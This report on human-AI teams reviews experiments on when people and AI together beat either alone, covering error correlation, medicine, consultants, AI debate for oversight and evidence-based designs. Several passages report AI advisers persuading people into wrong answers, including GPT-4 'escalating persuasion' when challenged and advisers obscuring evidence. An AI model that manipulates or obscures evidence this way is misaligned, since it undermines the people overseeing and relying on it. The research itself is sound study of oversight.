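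The person in the model knows how good each source is but ignores the overlap between the AI's clues and her own. If she already has less than half of the AI's clues, its advice always helps her. If she has more than half, a weak AI makes her less accurate than she would be alone, because double-counting the shared clues hurts her more than the few new ones help.

Whether the pair is more accurate than its better member then depends on both the overlap and the strength of the AI's evidence. When the person's own evidence is exactly as informative as general background knowledge and the overlap is 67%, the pair is best only if the AI's evidence is between about 0.7 and 1.1 times as strong as the person's. Below that range the person does better alone, and above it the AI does. At an overlap of 85%, the pair is not best at any strength of the AI's evidence.

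A person who correctly allowed for the overlap between her own information and the AI's would never lose accuracy by using its advice, and in this model the pair would always be more accurate than the AI alone. All the losses come from misjudging the overlap, and training or a better display might help people judge it. An AI system could, for instance, mark which of its reasons the doctor has already recorded in her notes.

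Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap depends mostly on the field and changes little from one AI model to the next. If a newer model draws more clues from the same pool, it picks up familiar and unfamiliar ones in roughly the same proportions. New sensors or new kinds of data could change that. Their argument is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured overlap across many real jobs.

### An AI of unknown quality

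The pumpkin formula requires knowing how accurate the AI is, but people often use a new model before anyone has tested it on their task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be sure of benefiting from an AI without knowing its accuracy. Despite the title, their theorems concern augmentation rather than complementarity, because they compare the pair only with the person alone.

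The person needs to believe that the AI's answers have at least some minimum connection with the truth. If her errors and the AI's are also uncorrelated or negatively correlated, she can use a rule that is guaranteed to improve on her own judgment. She uses her own answer to predict the AI's, compares the prediction with the AI's actual answer, and moves her estimate slightly in the direction of the difference. The difference is useful because it contains only what the AI adds to her view.

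The guarantee is much harder to get when errors are positively correlated, because the shared error must then be smaller than the AI's minimum connection with the truth multiplied by the fraction of the variation in her answers that is noise. She can therefore safely use an untested AI whose mistakes resemble hers only if its connection with the truth is strong enough or her answers are noisy enough.

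Byun and Wilder measured the correlation in two sets of predictions, using OpenAI's GPT-5, no longer a current model. The errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.22 for predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments.

The figure of 0.96 probably exaggerates how alike people and GPT-5 are, because a surprising election result makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, however differently they reasoned. The human forecasts also had an average squared error of 0.514, whereas answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give 0.25, so the sample or its scoring may be unusual.

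Byun and Wilder then tried to make the AI's errors less like human errors by changing its instructions, for example by telling it to correct for human mistakes. Only one of 12 attempts turned a positive correlation negative. In that attempt, asking for contrarian reasoning on the social science experiments moved the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. The AI's own predictions became worse, with an average squared error about 23% higher, but combining them with human predictions gave a result about 4% more accurate than before.

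### How often do people and AI make the same mistakes?

Other studies have measured how strongly the two members' right and wrong answers are correlated, and some also compared AI models with each other. The figures for the two medical datasets follow from the counts above.

| Task | Person and AI | Two AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting events | 0.96 | not given |
| Judging AI safety cases | 0.41 | 0.60 |
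| Colorectal endoscopy | 0.36 | not given |
| Spotting synthetic legal evidence | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.66 to 0.84 |
| Predicting social science experiments | 0.22 | not given |
| Knee MRI (simulated AI) | 0.04 | not given |

The two prediction tasks are scored by the size of the errors and the other tasks only by whether an answer was right, so small differences between rows mean little. But an AI's mistakes were more like another AI's than like people's in both studies that tested this.

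The safety figures come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), in which groups of three people scored 62.5% and an AI model scored 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored more than ten points above either. The gain from choosing perfectly between two AI models would have been smaller. The legal figures come from *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) and cover 999 images and four AI models. For both tasks, a second opinion from a person was more likely to be independent than one from another AI model.

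None of these figures is safe to apply to a new workplace. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that before adopting a language model, each hospital measure on its own cases how much the model's errors overlap with its clinicians' errors. The hospital should then keep the two sets of errors independent. It helps if doctors record their own answers before they see the AI's, as they did in all seven of Campagner and colleagues' datasets.

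### What merging would do to the gain

If the person and the AI are equally accurate, the formula for the best combination becomes very simple:

variance of the pair = variance of either alone × (1 + r) ÷ 2.

Averaging two equally accurate estimates halves the error variance if their errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.9, it reduces the variance by only 5%, and if the errors are always the same, it doesn't reduce it at all. A merger that made people and AI err in the same way would therefore remove the gain from combining their estimates.

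This could happen before their errors became identical. The farmer in the first example, who was half as accurate as the AI, stopped being useful when the correlation between their errors reached 0.5. People might reach that point without implants, just by learning their trade from the AI they are supposed to check.

A supporter of merging could reply that a merged mind would have both parties' evidence. If it weighed that evidence perfectly, it would be as accurate as the best possible pair, and it would avoid correlation neglect because it would know which clues it had already counted. This is a good reply, because the gain from combining different information doesn't depend on keeping two minds, as long as the information survives the merger and the merged mind weighs it correctly.

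Deciding how much weight to give each contribution is the difficult part. Suppose a merged mind gave the human contribution a weight of 50% when it should have been 14%. If the human and the AI were separate, anyone could compare their past guesses with the pumpkins' measured weights and correct the percentage. A merged mind would leave no separate guesses to compare, so people could measure its error but couldn't tell which contribution had caused it.

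Partnership doesn't guarantee that anyone will compare the two answers. The knee radiologists had two separate answers and still did worse than the AI. But the answers were recorded, so a hospital could find out that the radiologists had overruled the AI too often and tell them.

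## What have experiments on human-AI teams found?

On average, people working with an AI system have done better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The best-known evidence comes from a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The papers described 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone and both together. Many of the experiments tried several versions of a task, which gave 370 comparisons.

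One experiment might count correct answers while another measures errors in predicted house prices, so the researchers put all the results on a common scale, called Hedges' g. It divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores usually vary:

g = (average score of the pairs − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation.

(Hedges' version also shrinks the result slightly when the groups are small.) By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The table shows the main results.

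| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against its better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, when the person was stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, when the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, for creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, these averages would mean that the human-AI pair scored 6.4 points higher than the person alone and 2.3 points lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

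The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. A simpler reason is that when the person is stronger, the pair achieves complementarity by beating the person alone, which is also all that augmentation requires.

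When the AI was stronger, human-AI pairs scored 0.74 standard deviations above people alone and 0.54 below the AI alone. People followed only some of the AI's good advice.

Human-AI pairs also did better on creation tasks than on decision tasks. In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as whether a video is a deepfake. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) gives summarising social media posts and generating images as examples. The researchers' explanation is that creative work mixes inspiration with routine filling-in, so the person and the AI can each do a different part. The gain on creation tasks rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task is more certain.

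These averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace because the results varied enormously, and nearly all of that variation reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The review also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, where teamwork might help most. Picking the better member after seeing the scores slightly overstates that member's ability, because luck partly determines which one scores higher.

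The AI systems in the review are also old. Its cut-off came three months after the release of GPT-4, so nearly all of them were weaker than today's chatbots, and many could only classify things. But the same team's 2026 collection of results on generative AI showed a similar pattern, with human-AI pairs performing about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone.

### Did people have a chance to learn?

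In the 2024 review, people did not use AI significantly better when it explained its answers or stated how confident it was, though many designers had hoped they would. A re-analysis of the same 74 studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), offers a possible reason. In a typical experiment, people worked through 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never learned the right answers. Kahneman and Klein would not expect anyone to develop a reliable intuition about an AI system under those conditions.

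Only ten of the studies told people the right answers during the task. In those studies, human-AI pairs did slightly better than the better of the two working alone (g = 0.12), while in the others they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence that they differ from each other is weak.

The contrast was larger in experiments where the AI explained its answers. Pairs scored 0.30 above their better member when people also got feedback and 0.31 below it when they didn't. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, so people may need feedback to learn which explanations to doubt.

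Berger and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. None of the studies gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, and just 24 comparisons involved both feedback and explanations. The researchers who provided feedback may also have chosen tasks that suited people better.

Feedback could also help without leading to complementarity. In three studies with detailed records, people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. Following a better AI raises the pair's score towards the AI's, but not above it. To exceed the AI's score, people have to learn which of its answers are wrong.

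Some jobs provide much better feedback than others. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. A manager who follows an AI's advice and rejects a job applicant will probably never find out how well that applicant would have done.

### Four more questions out of 952

A newer experiment, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), tested a stronger AI on harder material, using 1,886 questions about long texts, obscure facts, advanced science and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer as its final one. Three to five people also answered each question, from a group of more than 420 recruited online. In the basic version, the people did not see the AI's answers, and software chose whose answer to use by comparing how confident the people and the AI were.

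On the 952 questions in the final test, the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the AI was right 68.9%. The best combination scored 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The experiment had almost no power to distinguish a gain that small from luck.

People were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised the score to only about 78%. The software that chose between their answers achieved less than a twentieth of that gain, because GPT-5-mini was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions about deception, its confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance. The software used GPT-5-mini's answer at least 93% of the time.

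The people were not experts, and scientists would surely have done better on the science questions. People and the AI also seemed to notice different things. In one set of questions about hidden agendas, people caught manipulation while the AI caught technical threats. Xu and colleagues think better methods could exploit such differences, but they haven't yet shown one that does.

An earlier experiment on fact-checking had better results. In *Human-AI complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that combining people's ratings with an AI's, according to how confident the AI was, worked better than using either alone. People relied too heavily on the AI when they saw its verdict and explanation, and judged better when they saw only the evidence it had found. Xu and colleagues point out that this experiment covered a single type of task, and their own results suggest that its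 success doesn't carry over easily to others.

### Doctors with and without AI

Medical experiments are a useful check because the participants are professionals. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose difficult written cases with their usual reference sources alone or with those sources and GPT-4. The typical doctor scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

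GPT-4 could evidently produce good answers, but the doctors gained little from them. The comparison was slightly unfair to the doctors, because the researchers had written careful instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors had to work out how to use it themselves.

A second trial by Goh's team, in 2025, tested 92 doctors on treatment decisions, such as what to do about an unexpected finding on a scan. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. So the first trial found neither clear augmentation nor complementarity, and the second found only augmentation.

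Members of the public did much worse. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. AI models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Some AI users left important symptoms out of their messages, and some didn't accept the right answer when the AI suggested it.

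All three studies used written cases, which remove one of the main advantages a doctor has over the AI. A doctor with a real patient can learn things that the case description leaves out, such as that the patient has a new parrot.

### Some people are better at working with AI

Information can get lost even when people have the whole question in front of them. For *ChatBench* (2025), Chang, Anderson and Hofman turned 396 multiple-choice questions into conversations between a person and a chatbot. On mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Users' descriptions of the problem were often less clear than the original question, though users sometimes caught the AI's mistakes.

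The gap between a strong AI and a weak one also narrowed when people used them. GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b when each worked alone. The gap was nine points for people who used the AI right away and five for those who first wrote down their own answer.

People vary in how much they gain. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed data from 667 people who had solved reasoning problems alone and with GPT-4o or Llama. GPT-4o raised their scores by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call this synergy, but this report calls it augmentation because the comparison is with people working alone.

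Their more original finding is that skill at working with AI is distinct from skill at solving problems alone. People who were good at working out what others know and don't know did better with AI, but no better without it. A user with this skill might realise that the chatbot can't see the diagram on her desk, and describe it. The quality of the AI's responses also varied with how well the same person took its perspective from one moment to the next, so a fixed trait such as education is less likely to explain the whole result. Showing that the skill can be taught would still require an experiment that trained people in perspective-taking.

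AI models may vary in a similar way. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models did work tasks themselves with how well they guided a worker through them. The model that was best at doing the work was a worse guide than another model on five of seven tasks. On three tasks, the worker did best with no guidance. A company that chooses the AI with the highest solo score may therefore not get the best assistant.

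### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

Most of these experiments don't test whether people should blend their thinking with an AI's or keep it separate. The consultant experiment comes closer. None of the consultants merged with GPT-4, but the "cyborgs" mixed their work with the model's throughout, while the "centaurs" kept their own work separate from it.

The 244 consultants used interview notes and business data to choose among a fictional company's three brands. Walsh writes in *3 ways to use AI* that the researchers scored each memo on whether it recommended the right brand and how persuasive it was.

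Candelon and colleagues distinguish the styles by who decides what needs doing and who decides how to do it. Centaurs decided both, cyborgs chose what to do but let the AI largely determine how, and self-automators left both to the AI. Nobody let the AI choose the tasks while deciding for themselves how to do them, perhaps because that arrangement resembles working for a boss.

The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes one "centaur" who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. A "cyborg" would typically have had the model do the analysis, questioned the result, added data and asked it to try again. "Self-automators" pasted everything into one or two prompts, and 44% of them submitted the output unchanged.

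Centaurs were the most accurate of the three groups. Centaurs and cyborgs wrote about equally persuasive memos, and self-automators wrote less persuasive ones. So cyborgs got no clear benefit on either measure from working more closely with the AI. Their lower accuracy than centaurs is also worrying when combined with their persuasiveness, because a persuasive memo that recommends the wrong brand can do more harm than a less persuasive one.

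Because the consultants chose their own styles, the centaurs may already have known more about business. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because someone who spots the right brand early has less reason to keep talking to a chatbot.

There were also few centaurs, about 34 people (14% of 244). If 70% of them had picked the right brand, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points. Candelon and colleagues rank the styles without giving their scores, so it is hard to judge how much the ranking would change in another group of consultants.

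An earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) suggests another explanation. They gave consultants from the same firm a business problem beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants who used the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those who didn't. Centaurs may therefore have been more accurate mainly because they relied less on an AI that was giving bad advice. On a task where GPT-4 was usually right, the self-automators might have been the most accurate.

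Some cyborgs questioned the model, as careful users should, and still came away believing a wrong answer. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that systems like GPT-4 respond to challenges by "escalating persuasion". If she is right, arguing with the AI could make a person's judgment less independent. A centaur who did her own calculation could compare her result with the AI's. Newer models may change their answers more readily when a user objects, but that would not help a user whose objection was wrong.

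The centaurs' advantage also fits a more general argument made by Riedl and Rosas (2026) in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. They distinguish information that several parts of a system share from information that is available only when the parts are combined. If two bank managers each know a different half of the code to a safe, they can open it only together. If both know the same half, they can't open it at all. Riedl and Rosas conclude that parts which are too tightly coupled only repeat each other. A cyborg who has absorbed the AI's view of the brands is like a manager who has forgotten her half of the code and learned her colleague's.

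Team members need to work toward a common goal as well as differ from one another. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which groups of ten AI agents proposed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. The groups did better only when their members both played different roles and aligned their guesses with the common goal. By the same reasoning, a person working with an AI would waste its abilities by never asking it anything useful.

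The styles also affected what the consultants learned. In follow-up interviews, centaurs seemed to have deepened their knowledge of business, while cyborgs had got better at using AI. Self-automators had gained neither. An organisation might therefore want its staff to practise both of the more active styles, even if one produces more accurate work on a given day.

A better test would randomly assign people to work as centaurs or cyborgs and compare them with people working alone and the AI working alone. It would cover both tasks that the AI does well and tasks that it does badly. None of the experiments above has done all of this, but some have randomly assigned parts of how people and the AI work together.

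### When researchers assign the roles

Researchers divided the task between the person and the AI in advance in only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review. In those three, the pairs scored on average 0.22 standard deviations above whichever member did better alone. That is well above the average of −0.27 for decision tasks generally, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain.

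Xu and colleagues tested two ways for people to help GPT-5-mini with the questions it was least confident about. In the first, which is closer to blending human and AI judgment, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, before giving their own. In the second, which is closer to dividing the work, the AI broke each question into about nine smaller ones, passed the ones it was unsure about to people and assembled the final answer from the results.

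Seeing the AI's two answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on the 122-question test. About two-thirds of the improvement came on questions the AI had answered correctly, although these made up less than two-fifths of the test. When the AI was wrong, people's improvement could easily have been chance. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

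Dividing the question into smaller ones produced uneven results. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on searching for facts, but fell by 42 on graduate-level science. Each figure is based on about 30 questions or fewer. Dividing the work didn't help with detecting deception, because the smaller questions left it out. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might have been hiding something, GPT-5-mini produced questions for people about gardening, but none about whether anybody was being deceptive.

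Dividing a task therefore works only if the division is sensible, and in this experiment the AI chose how to divide it. A person might have done it better, as the centaurs did when they kept control of the problem. Neither kind of help clearly beat the other overall. The comparison is also harder to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about whether people working on the smaller questions saw the AI's proposed answers.

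In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases. Some saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, and others gave theirs first. In both groups, the AI then summarized where the two opinions agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% for those using ordinary sources. The AI alone scored 90%.

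This result gives little support to the idea that people must commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. The difference between clinicians who answered first and those who saw the AI's answer first was small enough to be due to chance, and neither group matched the AI's score. Answering first may help mainly by leaving a record of the clinician's own answer.

The largest test of dividing work between people and AI was the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women in ordinary medical care to two forms of breast cancer screening. In the standard group, two radiologists examined every scan. In the other group, an AI system rated each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist examined each low-risk scan, and two examined each high-risk scan.

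Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, with 44% fewer readings by radiologists in the AI group. Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have caused harm. But results published in 2026 showed that the AI group also had no more cancers appearing between screenings than the standard group, and such cancers are often ones that screening missed. The trial showed that a fixed division of labour can improve on previous practice in real clinics, though it can't show complementarity because it had no group in which the AI worked alone.

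In creative work, people and AI can sometimes divide a task without anyone planning it. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) studied mixed groups making guesses in a search task. People tried a wide range of ideas, which kept the group from settling too early, and the AI worked efficiently through the promising ones. When the researchers instead paired two AI models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1, the gains were marginal.

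The people and the AI in those groups influenced each other without becoming alike. People made more unique guesses when AI was present, and the AI used a wider range of words when people were present. By contrast, the writers in Doshi and Hauser's study produced more similar stories when they took ideas from an AI. One difference is that each writer worked alone with the AI's suggestions, whereas people and AI in the search task contributed guesses to the same group.

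## Does it help to set human and machine reasoning against each other?

In the search task, people and AI stayed different without anyone planning it. Other researchers create disagreement on purpose by giving people and machines opposing roles. One makes a proposal and the other challenges it, as opposing sides have done in court for centuries.

Part of the case comes from psychology. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge others' attempts to persuade them. If so, we would expect people to be careless about their own arguments and demanding about everyone else's. Trouche and colleagues tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). People solved logic puzzles and gave their reasons, and the researchers later showed them one of their own arguments as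 if it were somebody else's. More than half of those who didn't recognize the argument as their own rejected it, and they rejected it more often when it was wrong.

A check is useful only if it can be right when the thing it checks is wrong. Someone who sets her kitchen clock by her watch can't use the clock to find out whether the watch is slow. Similarly, a person who has absorbed an AI's way of thinking is a poor check on it, and a person who had merged with it would be no check at all. This is a good reason to keep human and machine reasoning separate by design, but the person also has to look for mistakes and know enough to recognise them.

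In the experiments on cognitive surrender, people accepted a machine's wrong answers with little scrutiny, although Mercier and Sperber's theory suggests they should have judged those answers critically. Perhaps they hadn't yet formed an opinion for the AI to contradict. Designers have tried several ways to create a conflict between a person's opinion and the AI's.

### Two AI systems and a human judge

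In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges, so that people could supervise machines that know more than they do. Suppose an AI tells a house buyer that a 200-page survey mentions no damp, and its opponent replies that page 131 does. The buyer has no time to read the whole survey, but she can read page 131. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

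In their first test, the judge was a program that had to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59% to 89% when two competing AI agents chose the pixels. Debate later helped human judges too. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they weren't allowed to read. People were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after debates between AI models that could quote the story.

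Much of that gain may have come from the quotations. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews later experiments. When no text is hidden from the judges, debate doesn't consistently beat letting them answer directly. It also seems to help only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

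Judges often have strong opinions before a debate starts. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims about topics such as cloth masks. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either. In others, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an answer the researchers assigned, which was wrong about half the time.

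Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63% to 70%, while accuracy with a single adviser stayed at about 60%. Both groups of judges gained about seven points from debate. Each session took about 11 minutes.

When the judge was right at first and the single adviser was wrong, the judge switched to the wrong answer about half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which many errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opposing adviser can point the judge back to that evidence.

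Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Their experiments involved 507 people. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% in the main debate group, while a single adviser again produced no improvement.

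The 16-point gain is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages imply a group of about 90 people, which gives the final score a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the judges may have done no better than chance. A group that starts below 50% on a choice between two answers would also improve by guessing again. Rahman and colleagues' judges started well above 50%, so their smaller gain is better evidence.

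### Evidence without a verdict

In debate, AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. Another approach withholds the machine's recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which gives people evidence for and against each possibility and lets them choose which to explore. For example, the system would show a doctor which of a patient's symptoms fit flu, which don't, and how well the symptoms as a whole fit pneumonia, instead of telling her that the patient has flu.

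Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version for house prices. It measures how strongly each feature of a house supports a price range with the formula

weight of evidence = log [P(feature if the range is right) ÷ P(feature if it is wrong)].

If 60% of expensive houses are very well built, compared with 20% of other houses, then being very well built adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the log odds that a house is expensive. A feature equally common in both groups doesn't change the log odds, and one that is rarer in expensive houses lowers them.

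The researchers asked 302 people to judge whether 12 houses had low, medium or high prices. By design, the AI was wrong about six of them. When it was wrong, people who saw its prediction agreed with it 74% of the time, while people who saw only the evidence for all three ranges chose the same wrong answer 53% of the time. But the second group also differed from the AI more often when it was right (24% compared with 18%). Overall, the second group made slightly better judgments and took no longer.

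Evidence can mislead people as easily as a verdict can. In a follow-up with 95 people who explained their choices, one house had a high price, but the evidence pointed strongly to a medium one, and everyone who saw the evidence for all three price ranges chose medium.

Two later experiments found no improvement. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. People who could click to see the evidence had an average squared error of 0.23, compared with 0.17 for those who received only the AI's estimate and 0.20 for those without AI. These differences could be due to chance, but people who could see the evidence clearly took longer, spending 52 seconds per stranger compared with 41 for those given only the estimate. Only 63% of them opened the evidence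 on both sides for all four strangers.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Exploring evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds, compared with 28.9 with a plain recommendation, and made people no more accurate. It did affect how much evidence they needed before saying yes, which the researchers measured separately from their ability:

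ability = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)].

H is the share of real themes that people accept, and F is the share of false ones. Z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle, so 84% becomes about 1, 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. For example, two detectives judge equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects. One accuses 84% of the guilty and 50% of the innocent, and the other accuses 50% of the guilty and 16% of the innocent. Both are right 67% of the time and have an ability of 1, but the first accuses more innocent people because their threshold is −0.5 rather than 0.5.

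Recommendations lowered people's threshold by 0.19, or by 0.34 when they came with an explanation. With evidence alone, it was about the same as without AI. People who knew more about such puzzles were better at them, but their thresholds moved just as much. A lower threshold isn't always worse, and people in this game were very cautious to begin with. The shift matters more in police work or medicine, where a false accusation and a missed case have very different consequences.

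### Making people decide first

A simpler method is to delay the AI's answer until the person has had a chance to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient in 75% of the meals. The researchers tried three delays, in which people had to click to see the AI's suggestion, make a decision before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

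The three delays produced similar results. The table gives the share of meals in which the 199 people in the analysis picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI's suggestion with an explanation | 56% | 8% |
| AI's suggestion after a delay | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, a delay more than tripled the share of right answers. But people without AI did much better than that, so even those who had thought first often gave up a correct answer. Across all the meals, the delays made no clear difference, because they led to slightly fewer right answers when the AI was right.

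People also disliked the delays. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their tendency to follow bad advice. People who enjoy difficult thinking benefited more than those who don't. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion did no better than those who saw it first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three designs of this kind failed to reduce bias from AI advice in psychiatric judgments about who might become violent.

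Deciding first can also make people stubborn. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to use it, even though it was more accurate than they were.

### AI that criticises

An AI system can also challenge the person directly. Sarkar (2024) argues in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* that AI should act as a "provocateur" that offers counterarguments and asks questions about people's work. This comes closest to Mercier and Sperber's idea, because the AI looks for flaws in an argument that someone else made.

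In most tests so far, AI has raised doubts about its own suggestions. In *It makes you think* (2025), 24 people drew up shortlists with an AI system that proposed ways to compare the candidates, then criticised its own proposals and suggested alternatives. The criticisms got people to think more about their choices, but the study didn't measure whether the shortlists improved. How people felt about the criticisms depended partly on how urgent and important the task was.

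In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 214 people. An AI system planned and drafted a piece of writing, such as a report on product reviews. Before judging the draft, some people answered questions about what the plan assumed, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some about both. A fourth group answered no questions.

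Questions about assumptions were the most effective at stopping people from accepting poor work, and they didn't make the task feel harder. Combining them with "what if" questions may have been no better than asking no questions at all. But people found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a company that chose between designs by asking its users would probably pick the less effective one.

### What if the AI is usually right?

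All these methods protect people from bad advice and get in the way of good advice. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right. If a method raises accuracy by g points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by c points when the AI is right, it helps overall only if

(1 − p) × g > p × c,

which is the same as p < g ÷ (g + c).

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges with a single AI adviser reached the right answer in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. Judges who saw a debate were right in 70%. Compared with a single adviser, debate therefore raised accuracy by 33 percentage points when the adviser would have been wrong and lowered it by 14 when the adviser would have been right. The other experiments allow similar calculations.

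| Method | Gain when the AI is wrong | Loss when the AI is right | Stops helping when the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate instead of one adviser | 33 points | 14 points | 70% of the time |
| Evidence instead of a recommendation | at most 21 points | 7 points | at most 76% of the time |
| A delay before the suggestion | 19 points | about 5 points | about 79% of the time |

These limits are rough because they depend on the assumption that people would treat a more reliable AI the same way. People would probably follow it more readily, which would make good advice more helpful and bad advice more harmful.

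Even so, many AI systems are now above all three limits. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the AI models that served as judges were typically right about 85% to 95% of the time before any debate, when nobody had given them false beliefs. Someone with a routine question like those would usually do better to take one good model's answer than to spend ten minutes judging a debate.

The case for setting human and machine reasoning against each other is much stronger when some mistakes are worse than others. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it might be when deciding whether to perform surgery or shut down a power station, the limit for debate rises from 70% to about 96%.

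Irving and colleagues had a different purpose, which was to use the judges' verdicts to train AI systems to be honest, so a slow debate could improve millions of later answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate for this purpose, with a fairer comparison in which the single adviser doesn't have to defend false answers.

*AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations stopped people from following bad advice only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. A completed crossword is easy to check, but checking a summary of a long contract requires reading the contract.

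### Can a persuasive machine win when it is wrong?

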